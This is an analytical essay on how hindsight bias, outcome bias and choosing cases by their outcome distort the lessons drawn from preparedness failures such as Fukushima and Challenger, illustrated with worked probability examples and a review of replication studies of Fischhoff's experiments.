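# Hindsight Bias and Case Selection in Lessons Drawn from Preparedness Failures

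## What it means to say that an unexamined assumption caused a disaster

Organisations prepare for rare dangers by planning for a scenario, such as a river reaching a certain height or an earthquake of a certain strength. A flood authority, for example, builds its walls to match the river height in its scenario. Such a plan works only if many things are true, for instance that the telephones will work or that the water will come from the river side. A preparedness failure is a disaster for which an organisation had plans or defences that did not fit what happened. Reviewers often conclude that the plan rested on an unexamined assumption, which is something that had to be true for the plan to work but that nobody responsible had tested or questioned before the event.

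Fukushima is a standard example. In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and workers struggled to control the damaged reactors. The accident forced more than 100,000 people out of their homes, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the foreword to the IAEA's report on the accident, its Director General, Yukiya Amano, wrote that a major factor was the widespread belief in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were so safe that an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable". He wrote that plant operators accepted this belief and that neither regulators nor the government challenged it.

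Findings like Amano's lead easily to general advice. James Dewar's RAND handbook, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), starts from the premise that unwelcome surprises often go back to an assumption that an organisation's leaders did not anticipate or had "forgotten" they were making, so leaders should look for such assumptions in advance. A reviewer knows which assumption failed, but a planner must look for it among the dozens or hundreds that Dewar estimates any significant plan contains, most of them unstated and most of them harmless. Identifying the dangerous assumption afterwards therefore does not show that anyone could have picked it out beforehand.

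### The lesson carried over to AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the lesson to artificial intelligence. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) The risks behind the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, the Bhopal disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were, they write, "well-known beforehand", but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting on them. They set out six "unlearned lessons", each with past failures that illustrate it and a habit of the AI industry that in their view repeats the mistake. They pair Chernobyl, where the Soviet leadership's demand for faster construction led the industry to ignore hazards, with talk of an AI race. They pair Challenger, where NASA no longer understood at which temperatures the shuttle could safely fly,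 with treating good benchmark scores as a sign of safety.

They say reviewers should generally assume that people inside a failing system acted in good faith on the information they had. But "well-known beforehand" fits only part of their material. They attribute underestimated risk partly to limited imagination, with designers allowing for fewer behaviours than the real system was capable of. They repeat the sociologist Charles Perrow's point that designers who foresee a failure will probably design it out. In their account of Chernobyl, the late shift did not recognise that the reactor was in a hazardous condition. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping it.

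Fukushima is in their opening list but is not discussed separately, and Amano's account of it is nearly the opposite of "well-known". The two descriptions could both be true if some specialists knew of the danger and the regulators never pursued it. Anyone who wants to do better next time would need to know whether that happened.

### Three histories behind one word

Suppose a town keeps its low streets dry with electric pumps. The river rises, water reaches the substation that feeds the pumps, and the low streets flood. Reviewers conclude that the flood plan "rested on the unexamined assumption that the pumps would have power". At least three histories could fit that finding.

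Perhaps nobody noticed the assumption. The water department had a map of its pumps and the electricity company had a map of its substations, but no one ever compared the two.

The planners may instead have noticed the risk and accepted it. In that case, they wrote the dependence into the plan, put the chance of water reaching the substation at one in 200 a year, and priced a diesel generator. The council then chose to spend the money on a higher wall.

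Alternatively, somebody noticed the problem but lost the argument. The pump engineer wrote two memos warning that the substation would flood before the streets did, and the director read both but refused to approve the generator.

Strictly speaking, only the town that never compared its maps had an unexamined assumption. It needed to search for its assumptions, and the organised way to do this is a scenario audit, a deliberate review that lists the assumptions behind a plan or safeguard and asks what happens if each is false. Someone planning a first date on a restaurant patio does a small scenario audit by writing down that it won't rain, that the car will start and that the other person eats seafood, and then working out what to do if any of these is wrong.

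The dinner example comes from Dewar, whose method is the closest established form of the audit. Planners first identify the assumptions in a finished plan. They then pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan depends heavily on them) and vulnerable (events could plausibly overturn them). For each of these they choose signposts, which are signs that the assumption is failing (a forecast of rain); shaping actions, which help to keep it true (taking the car in for repair); and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure (asking a neighbour today about borrowing their car on Friday). A premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why, serves the same purpose. Kroll and colleagues recommend it for AI, partly because it makes people feel free to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

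In the town with two maps, one line reading "the substation stays dry" might have been enough. *Anatomy of a disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines a harder case, the 1988 fuselage failure of Aloha Airlines Flight 243, to dispute the idea that every failure implies an error and could, in principle, have been foreseen. Downer calls the exception an "epistemic accident", in which engineers act on a belief that is well founded by the standards of the day but turns out to be false. Auditors working with the same knowledge would have had no reason to mark the belief as doubtful.

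The town that accepted the risk may not have made a mistake, since one-in-200 floods do happen. To judge its decision, we need to know whether one in 200 was a fair estimate and whether the council revisited it as the river and the town changed. An audit would have found an assumption that was already in the plan. It could still have helped indirectly because, as Dewar points out, assumptions that were once explicit get buried in standard procedure until nobody can challenge them, and a periodic review brings them back. But an organization can find an assumption and still not deal with it honestly. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, then responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold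 bonds at a loss, and the run that followed destroyed it.

A third document repeating the two memos would have changed little for the pump engineer, who lacked the power to make the director act. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers who met in 1940 to think of events that could plausibly lead to conflict. One of them suggested a Japanese air attack on a navy base in Hawaii. The exercise had brought up the possibility, as an audit can, but the group dismissed it out of hand. Kroll and colleagues think the response to such warnings depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a given concern as decisive, instead of debating it afresh each time. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Managers there commit in advance to a limit on failures, delay new features when a service exceeds it, and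 make overriding the limit deliberately difficult. Kroll and colleagues also warn that an official critic without independence or influence can provide only the appearance of scrutiny, so an audit in the engineer's town might even have done harm.

### What knowing the outcome does to a review

After the disaster, a reviewer has to work out which of these histories took place, knowing things that nobody knew beforehand. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once the outcome is known, how likely or foreseeable it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, give the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had a 60% chance of winning the presidency and who, after the victory, is sure the chance in August was at least 80%. They separate three levels of the bias, and people in a flooded town would probably hear all three. "I said it would happen" is a fault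 of memory, "it had to happen" is a belief about the world, and "I knew it would happen" is a belief about one's own foresight.

It is still reasonable to learn from disasters. Roese and Vohs distinguish between using new knowledge to make present decisions and using it to judge past ones. A doctor should use today's X-ray to treat today's patient, but should not blame a colleague for missing on last year's X-ray what only today's reveals. By the same reasoning, buying a generator after the flood is sensible. The wider lesson, that towns should find assumptions like this one in advance, is harder to justify because it depends on how easy this one was to find, which is a judgement about the past. Fischhoff (2025), in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, warns that people who underestimate how much they had to learn may come to see the past as unsurprising, and so face many surprises in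 the future. A planner who sees the past this way will expect too much of an audit.

Hindsight bias also shows in how reviews are written. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can spot biased passages in news, lists one sign of it as citing early warnings selectively without mentioning the uncertainty at the time. A review that reports the disagreement and then concludes that the critics were right does not count as biased. A reviewer who has also considered the other evidence from the time may therefore be fair in calling a problem "well-known beforehand".

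Outcome bias is a different error from hindsight bias: rating the quality of a decision by how it turned out, with the information available to the decider held fixed, as when people think worse of a surgeon's decision to perform an operation with an 8% death rate because the patient died. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, explain that hindsight bias shifts the estimate of the odds, while outcome bias remains even when everyone agrees what the odds were. A council that accepted a one-in-200 flood risk would therefore be open to harsher judgment after a flood, even from people who agreed on that figure. Baron and Hershey allow that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge knows little else about what the decider knew. They also note that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

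Choosing cases because they ended in failure, known as selection on the outcome, cannot show how often the same feature occurs without failure. A driver who always wears a seat belt will find that it was fastened on every day with a flat tyre, but it was also fastened on every other day. Geddes (1990) writes in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that research designed this way can collect "only half the information needed". Kroll and colleagues write that the preconditions of disaster "exist widely within the information technology sector". If they do, many firms have them and have had no disaster so far, and the preconditions alone cannot show which firm will be next. Kroll and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the absence of trouble never proves a system safe. That is true, but the base rate, meaning how often something happens across all comparable cases,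 is still unknown.

Survivorship, the filtering by which some cases stay in the record or in memory while others drop out, makes the base rate harder to recover. People keep the memo that correctly warned of a disaster and lose track of the false alarms. A near miss may leave no file.

### Four questions for the record

Because memory is unreliable after the event, the useful questions are ones that documents from before the event can answer.

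1. Was the assumption written down or otherwise visible before the event?
2. Did anyone dispute it on record?
3. Could people at the time have told that dispute apart from the other warnings they were getting?
4. Was there an affordable action that would have changed the result?

An assumption can be more or less visible before a disaster. The town that never compared its maps had each of them on file. Any dispute over an assumption has to be on record, because after a flood many people will sincerely remember having worried. If the assumption was in the plan and nobody objected, the planners probably accepted it, but a dated memo from the engineer and a refusal mean that somebody overruled the engineer.

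Opinions divide most sharply over how to tell warnings apart. Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Hindsight bias* that preventing the loss of Challenger would have meant attending to every warning that looked as severe as the one about its O-rings, the rubber seals that failed in the cold, and that such a policy would have cost far more than fixing the seals. One reader of the essay objected that Richard Feynman, the physicist who sat on the Challenger inquiry, had asked for just such a general policy. Another thought that people responsible for preventing terrorism had been worried about something much like the September 2001 attacks before they happened, and that their superiors had ignored them. The reply was to ask which other fifty things they had been worried about.

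Whether a warning was affordable to act on depends partly on how many other warnings came with it. If a pump engineer wrote two memos in ten years, both about the substation, acting on them would have required one generator, placed on high ground because the substation yard would also have flooded. If the engineer wrote forty memos with equal urgency, about the sluice gates, the control-room roof and much else, acting on the one that mattered would have meant paying to act on all forty.

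## What a set of failures can show

Suppose somebody kept files on 1,000 safety programmes, including those that never made the news. In 950 of them, the plan rests on an unexamined assumption. In the other 50, somebody has checked every assumption that matters. Over ten years, 19 of the 950 and one of the 50 end in disaster.

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexamined assumption | 19 | 931 | 950 | 2% |
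| Assumptions checked | 1 | 49 | 50 | 2% |
| All programmes | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

A commission that reads only the 20 disaster files will find an unexamined assumption in 19 of them, or 95%. But the risk of disaster was 2% with or without such an assumption, so the commission has learned only how common unexamined assumptions are. Twenty files chosen at random would have shown about the same proportion.

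The disaster column alone fits almost any conclusion, because the commission would read the same 20 files whether half or nearly all of the 1,000 programmes had an unexamined assumption. If 500 had one and 500 did not, the risk of disaster would be 3.8% with an unexamined assumption and 0.2% without, and the commission would be right to warn against unexamined assumptions. If 990 had one and only 10 did not, the risks would be 1.9% and 10%, and leaving assumptions unexamined would look protective.

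Filling in the other column doesn't establish cause, because organisations may audit the projects they consider riskiest. If the 50 checked programmes would have had a 10% risk of failure without the checking, then 2% is a large improvement that the table doesn't show.

### Adding the missing cases

Geddes tested how adding the missing cases changes a conclusion drawn from successes alone. Scholars of economic development had looked at fast-growing countries, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept labour under tight control, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and regular, legal strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia,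 repression seemed to account for more than half of the variation in growth. Across the wider set of developing countries it accounted for 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Geddes cautions that this simple test cannot prove the theory false, since other factors might be masking a real effect.

The East Asian result shows how researchers can select on the outcome without noticing. Average growth in the region was 5.2% a year, against 1.0% in Africa, so choosing to study the region was nearly the same as choosing countries for their high growth, even though the specialists had not done that. Someone who studies "events that led to a public inquiry" makes a similar choice.

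Geddes considers such studies ideal for working out in detail how something came about, and they suggest causes that nobody had thought of. They can also explain differences among the chosen cases, such as why one flooded town evacuated in time and another did not, but they cannot test the theory they suggest.

### When failures alone are enough

Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, defends studying only cases where an event occurred when the aim is to test whether a condition is necessary for it. A condition is necessary if the event never happens without it, so the researcher checks whether the condition was present in every case. Cases where the event didn't happen don't test this claim, because a necessary condition makes the event possible but doesn't guarantee it.

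Geddes and Dion both discuss a test of the sociologist Theda Skocpol's argument that military pressure from abroad helps to bring on social revolutions. Geddes checked the argument against Latin American countries whose class and village structure fitted the theory. In seven cases, a country lost a war badly and had no revolution within twenty years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without such a defeat. Only Bolivia had both, losing a war in 1935 and having a revolution in 1952. Geddes thought the seven defeats without revolution cast doubt on Skocpol's argument. Dion considers them irrelevant if the claim is that pressure is necessary for revolution, in which case only Mexico and Nicaragua count against it. A looser definition of pressure might make those two cases fit. Geddes had already objected that it would also add dozens of cases of pressure without revolution,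 but those would not count against a claim of necessity either.

A planner would instead want to know from the same history whether defeat raised the chance of revolution. Nine countries over some 160 years make about 70 twenty-year periods. A revolution occurred in one of the eight periods that followed a defeat (12%) and in two of the remaining 60 or so (3%). Only one revolution followed a defeat, so the difference could easily be luck, but it illustrates how a factor can matter a good deal without being either necessary or sufficient.

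Dion also works out how many failures such a test needs. The calculation starts by giving even odds to two hypotheses, that every revolution follows a crisis of the state and that only half of them do. One revolution that follows a crisis raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 67%. Four in a row raise it to 94%, and a fifth takes it past 95%, the usual threshold in statistics. So five well-chosen cases can be enough, which helps researchers who study rare disasters.

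The number of cases needed depends on the rival hypothesis. If states are so often in crisis that 90% of revolutions would follow one anyway, the researcher needs nearly 30 revolutions in a row that followed a crisis to show that revolutions require one. Weakening the claim to "95% of revolutions", so that a single exception does not refute it, raises the number to 52. Among the 1,000 safety programmes, 95% have an unexamined assumption, so by the same method it would take nearly 60 disasters without an exception to show that disasters require one. The commission has 20 disasters, including one exception.

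### Conditions that are nearly always there

Even a successful test may prove very little. Dion points out that every American presidential election follows a graduation ceremony, though nobody thinks elections depend on graduations. Elections do depend on oxygen, but that does not help distinguish election years from other years.

Dion shows that the obvious remedy, comparing years with and without elections, can mislead in both directions. It could lead a researcher to reject oxygen, which is necessary for an election but present every year, and to accept election-night television, which no election needs but which appears almost only on election nights. Dion recommends defining the condition precisely and choosing cases that differ in as many other ways as possible. He also describes how a later researcher can innocently stretch a definition until every case fits.

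The label "unexamined assumptions" is easy to stretch. A plan would presumably have worked if all its assumptions had held, so almost by definition a preparedness failure involved a false one. The testable claim is that nobody had examined that assumption, which depends on what a reviewer counts as examination. A reviewer who wants to blame the director might count one line in an appendix, while one who wants to blame the method might not. A definition fixed before anyone opens the files, such as "no dated document raises the question", would at least hold both reviewers to the same standard.

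A condition that is present everywhere can still be worth removing. Fire needs oxygen, and filling a server room with inert gas prevents fire, even though the presence of oxygen doesn't help an engineer predict which room will burn. Assumptions can't be removed in this way because every plan depends on them. An audit can examine only some of them, and a study of disasters does not show how many an auditor would have to check before finding the one that mattered.

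Seawright (2002) argues in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation* that every case in a sensibly defined population adds information, not only the failures. His reanalysis of two well-known studies found that sampling from all cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only those where the event occurred. In the example of the safety programmes, if disasters required an unexamined assumption, none of the 50 checked programmes could fail, so each one that avoids disaster supports the claim. The support is very weak, because at a 2% risk of disaster per programme, all 50 would avoid it by luck more than a third of the time.

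### Learning only from survivors

Managers who study successful companies see only the other column of the table. Of the 980 programmes that had no disaster, 931, or again 95%, rest on an unexamined assumption. A consultant who interviewed only people from those 980 programmes could conclude that highly reliable organisations have a habit of not checking their assumptions.

Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, shows that a sample of survivors can be misleading. A risky practice that makes no difference to average performance will tend to look beneficial among the survivors. Imagine 100 cautious firms that each earn 5% a year, and 100 bold firms of which half earn 25% and half lose 15%. The average is 5% in both groups. But the losing firms close, and an observer then sees bold firms earning 25% and cautious ones earning 5%.

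Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker described them as persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that a person would need the same traits to fail spectacularly. He also tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth, a habit that presumably doesn't set them apart from unsuccessful ones. When he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures, they said they hadn't, because they were interested in success.

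In safety, the two errors reinforce each other. A plant that skips an inspection saves money every year in which nothing goes wrong, and managers at other plants can see the savings. Plants that had accidents have closed or changed their practices, so managers no longer see them skipping inspections. Accident investigators see only the plants that had accidents, and they find a skipped inspection every time. Managers come to think the habit is efficient and investigators come to think it is reckless, but neither group knows how it affects the risk.

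### A study of 500 disasters

In *Mastering Uncertainty*, the physicist and risk researcher Didier Sornette (2025) writes that he and Dmitry Chernov examined over 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters, and that these share "strikingly similar roots" in the concealment of risk information. He says that the organisations' culture, misaligned incentives and fear of blame suppressed signs of danger. The two identified more than thirty recurring causes, including "no bad news" cultures, pressure for short-term profit and regulators who had grown too close to the industry. Because organisations create this blindness themselves, Sornette thinks they can in principle correct it.

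The figure of 500 probably comes from a different work, *Critical risks of different economic sectors* (2019), which examines how risks differ between sectors using more than 500 cases, about 230 from production and 280 from services. Chernov's doctoral thesis, *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission* (2015), which Sornette supervised, describes a detailed study of concealment in 45 past disasters and five risky situations still in progress. It also reports that a brief analysis of hundreds of disasters found distorted information before or during "some" of the major ones. So the evidence that concealment is a shared cause comes mainly from about 50 cases.

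Forty-five disasters could still be enough to support the claim that disasters require concealment. If concealment occurred in all 45, and 90% of organisations hide bad news anyway, Dion's method would raise the claim's probability from 50% to 99%. But the method requires cases drawn at random from all disasters. Chernov presents his under the heading "Examples of risk information concealment practice", which suggests that he chose them because they involved concealment. Dion warns against this too, saying that a researcher who believes revolutions need a charismatic leader must not choose revolutions by any criterion connected with charisma.

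Even a random sample of failures would include no cases without a disaster. Many workplaces have short-term profit pressure and bosses who dislike bad news, and most of them never have a disaster. Nobody can tell from these cases how many chemical plants with both features ran for forty years and closed without one. The five unfinished cases, which include the growth of shale energy, are in one respect the most useful in the thesis, because Chernov recorded his judgement before anyone knew how they would end.

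The study is valuable in the way Geddes thinks such studies are. It lists mechanisms that keep bad news from moving up the organization, which a manager can then look for. It does not show how much safer fixing them would make the plant.

### How much a warning is worth

The claim that signals of danger existed also covers only disasters. Sornette writes that his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in the Chinese stock market. To judge the group's method, we would need to know how often it gives false warnings.

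Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year. Warnings come before 90% of disasters, but they also come in 30% of quiet years, when no disaster happens. In 100,000 such years there will be about 100 disasters, 90 of them after a warning, and 99,900 quiet years, 29,970 of them with a warning. So of the 30,060 years with a warning, 90 end in disaster, or about 0.3%. A reviewer who goes through the 100 disasters finds an ignored warning in 90 of them, but when each warning arrived, the manager faced odds of about 330 to 1 against a disaster.

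In *Hindsight Evidence*, the legal scholar Wittlin (2016) explains the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A juror who thinks the odds of guilt are 1 to 3, and then hears testimony that is six times as likely if the accused is guilty as if they are innocent, should move to odds of 6 to 3. The plant's warnings have a ratio of 90% to 30%, or 3, so a warning triples the odds of disaster, but they remain tiny. For a warning to raise the chance of disaster to 10%, the ratio would have to be about 111, which would require warnings in fewer than 1% of quiet years.

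Some types of warning may well be much more common before disasters than in quiet years. Suppose a memo that gives measurements and names a component comes before 30% of disasters but appears in only one quiet year in 1,000. It is then 300 times as common before disasters, and it raises the chance of disaster from 0.1% to about 23%. An inquiry that counts every expression of worry in the files as a warning will mix such memos with general complaints and lose the distinction that could have helped the manager.

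Even a poor warning can justify a cheap precaution. A 0.3% chance of a $100 million disaster is an expected loss of $300,000. Once the warning has arrived, a measure that reliably protects the plant for the year is worth buying at $200,000 but not at $1 million. So an ignored warning in the file may show that the managers should have hired a night watchman, but not that they should have shut the plant.

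### What a disaster does say about the risk

A reviewer can still learn something from a single event. Wittlin's example is a toaster that explodes. Dangerous toasters explode more often than safe ones, so the explosion is evidence that this toaster was dangerous.

Suppose engineers cannot tell whether a dam has a 1% or a 10% chance of failing in any given year, and they think the two equally likely. Their best estimate is the average, 5.5%. If the dam then fails, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of 10%, because a failure is ten times as likely at that rate, and the estimate rises to about 9.2%. The engineers should use that figure for the next dam built to the same design. A year without a failure would have changed the estimate much less, from 5.5% to about 5.3%.

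The years before a failure are also evidence. After ten quiet years, the estimate should have fallen to 3.5%. A failure in the eleventh year raises it to 8.1%, slightly below the 9.2% that follows a failure in the first year. A reviewer who leaves out the quiet years will overestimate the hazard, though in this example not by much.

This reasoning becomes hindsight bias when the engineers claim that they would have said 9.2% before the failure, or that somebody else should have, because the right answer at that point was 5.5%.

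The law professor Sanchirico shows in *Finding Error* (2003) that judging what somebody else should have said is harder than judging oneself. A company that designed a product probably knew things about its dangers that a juror doesn't know, and may not want to reveal them. An accident makes it more likely that the product was dangerous, and therefore that the company had seen signs of danger. So the outcome is legitimate evidence about what the company knew, provided that the company was in a position to know and that nobody can simply look the answer up.

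His proposed experiment quantifies this. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black, another holds 25 red and 75 black, and a coin toss decides which one is used. Group 1 sees one ball drawn in private. Group 2 then sees a red ball drawn in public and has to say what Group 1 believed before that draw. Group 2 should put the chance that the urn is mostly red at 75%, and should raise its estimate that Group 1 saw a red ball from 50% to 62.5%. Its best guess at Group 1's earlier confidence that the urn was mostly red is then about 56%. Someone who ignored the public draw would say 50%, and someone who assumed Group 1 had shared their present view would say 75%.

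The correct answer is nearer to ignoring the outcome than to projecting it backwards, but how near depends entirely on how much Group 1 had seen. The experimenter knows this in the urn case, but nobody knows it in an inquiry, and nobody agreed beforehand on the odds that the plant was dangerous. Two honest reviewers can therefore assign different amounts of blame for the same accident without either being biased. Laboratory studies have a milder form of the same problem. Volunteers who read one page about a company's decision may reasonably suppose that the company knew more than the page includes, and Sanchirico argues that some of what researchers measure as bias could be this sensible inference. He also suggests that if people draw this inference too weakly, the bias might compensate, so that removing it would make their verdicts worse.

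Wittlin wants courts to use outcomes more often but accepts that hindsight bias is real and troubling. By Sanchirico's own reasoning, the outcome is only a stand-in for what the decision-makers knew, so it adds nothing once a reviewer has a complete record of that knowledge. Reviewers therefore have good reason to read the memos before reaching a verdict.

### Events that come early

The date at which a study ends can also distort its conclusions. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that inflation tends to come under control as rival groups tire of competing. His case study of Chile ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation. Data through 1972 show no sign that the groups had tired of competing.

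*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) finds a systematic bias in forecasting records. A forecast such as "there is a 10% chance of a major earthquake here within 30 years" can come true on any day, but it can fail only when the 30 years are over. Anyone who checks a set of such forecasts before then can find some that have come true but none that have failed. In 2008 the US Geological Survey gave parts of California less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 over the next three decades. The Ridgecrest earthquakes, which reached magnitude 7.1, struck one of those areas in 2019. The forecast runs until 2038, so it is too early to count this as a bad miss.

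Lehmann tested the effect by simulating a forecaster who always knows the exact probabilities. Across 100,000 simulated events, the forecasts looked too low at every checkpoint until the last deadline had passed, when they matched the outcomes almost perfectly. He then took 2,018 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Only 35 of them had deadlines after he collected the data, in August 2024. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. If Kabul had held out, the question would still have been open and so missing from his data. Including those 35 questions raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The distortion can also make a forecaster who habitually overstates risks look more accurate than he is.

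Lehmann's remedy is to leave out any forecast whose deadline has not yet passed, even if the event has already happened. Where that would mean waiting until 2038, he suggests asking forecasters for a separate probability for each year, so that the forecasts for past years can be checked.

Suppose 1,000 towns build flood walls, and engineers expect the river to top each wall once in 200 years on average. If the engineers are exactly right, about 50 towns will flood within a decade, and an inquiry in each one will find that the wall failed much sooner than anyone expected. Fifty floods would match the engineers' forecast and 150 would show that it was badly wrong, but only someone who knows that there were 1,000 walls can tell the difference.

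## Experiments on how people judge decisions once they know the outcome

Someone reviewing a real disaster cannot find out what they would have thought of the plan without knowing how it ended. An experimenter can estimate the effect of that knowledge by giving two randomly assigned groups the same account and telling only one group the outcome. Any difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance comes from knowing the outcome.

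### A war in Nepal

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, used this design in the experiments that began the modern study of hindsight bias. More than 350 students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and fought in their own mountains, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. Other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients.

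Fischhoff offered four possible endings to each story. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group of students estimated the chance of each ending without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence reporting one of the endings as fact, a different one for each group, so three of the four received a false report.

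Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average. Those who read that the British had won put the chance at 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the stories, and in every one, students who had read an ending rated it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only about 2% of those who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

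Being told that an event had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The odds rose more for unlikely endings, and the largest increase was about three and a half times, when the probability given to one ending of the Atlanta story went from 11% to 31%. Even an increase that large would raise the remembered risk only to about one in 58 for the town that accepted a one-in-200 flood. A reviewer who had that figure in mind might still think the council had behaved reasonably. But none of Fischhoff's endings started below about 6%, so the experiments cannot show what happens to judgements of very rare events.

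The students also rated how much each sentence of the passage had mattered. One sentence said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read no ending rated its importance at 4.3 out of 7, those who believed that the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Reviewers of a flooded town may well judge the memos in its files the same way, treating the one about the substation as important and those about the sluice gates as unimportant.

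### Whether people notice

Some of this shift could be reasonable learning, as when a dam's failure raises the estimate of its risk. Fischhoff therefore ran a second experiment in which knowing the ending should not have changed people's answers. He had 80 statistics students read a story with its ending and answer as they would have if they had not known it. The instruction to ignore the ending made almost no difference, and their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not known it.

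This experiment has two weaknesses. Fischhoff reused the answers of the uninformed students in the first experiment instead of recruiting a new group. The effect also varied a great deal between stories, averaging about 13 points for each of the two patients but only about one point for the war in Nepal. Fischhoff could see no reason for the weak result except chance.

The third experiment is closest to what a reviewer does. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how students at other universities, who had not known the ending, had answered. Those who knew the ending gave guesses 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Sanchirico's point about private information does not apply here, because the other students had read only the same 150 words.

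Fischhoff also describes a study of memory that he ran with Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Quite a few events that they had called very unlikely went on to happen, but they recalled almost no such cases.

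### Two replications that disagree

Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated two of the classic experiments very closely. Their rerun of Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people have to ignore the ending, had 890 participants and found a clear bias, with an average effect size (d) of 0.60. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. At 0.60, the average person who knows the ending gives it a higher probability than about 73% of the people who don't.

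They also repeated, with 608 participants, a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff in which people read about scientific studies and some of them learned the results. FORRT, a network of researchers that keeps a public atlas of attempts to repeat published studies, records a successful replication with an effect of 0.40 on its page for the experiment, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

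Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, also reran the second experiment, with 431 people in Brazil. They published their plan in advance, which stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. They found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who didn't. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of 0.12, and they concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well.

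The two teams worked from the same experiment, and both used far more people than Fischhoff had. If the Brazilian team divided its participants evenly among five groups, as in Fischhoff's first experiment, each group had about 86 people. Comparing two groups of that size would almost always detect an effect of 0.60 but would miss one of 0.39 more than a quarter of the time. The Brazilian team's failure to replicate the result is therefore hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one Chen and colleagues found, but much easier to reconcile with a modest one. The country, the sample and the stories may also matter, since Fischhoff's 1975 results for the war story differed so much from those for the stories about patients.

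A null result in this experiment could mean that the Brazilian participants set the outcome aside, or that it never influenced them. The pooled effect is also less clearly null than it looks, because Seda and colleagues report a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.37, which excludes zero. However, the interval's midpoint is 0.22, well above the stated effect of 0.12, so one of the figures may be misprinted.

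The FORRT atlas lists three replications of *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, one successful and two failed. This count probably makes the evidence look worse than it is. The two failures, a Brazilian paper and Pinto (2024), both added a test of depressive symptoms and report their results in almost the same sentence, so they may well describe one project. A crude average of the two effects, weighted by sample size, is about 0.44.

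### The size of the effect

That average is close to those found in larger collections of studies. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effects from 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished. The mean effect was 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.42. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who don't know it would.

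An earlier review by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and described the overall effect as small, with a correlation of 0.17. That is about 0.35 on the scale used for the later figure, so the two estimates are close. Whether the effect counts as small depends on the context. A shift of this size will seldom make a reasonable decision look outrageous, but it can change the judgment in a close case.

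The average also mixes different tasks. Many experiments use almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the length of a river, and both reviews found unusually large effects for these. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects in studies of real events or case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. A disaster is a real event with a bad outcome, so the overall average may overstate how much hindsight shifts people's estimates of the odds in a disaster review.

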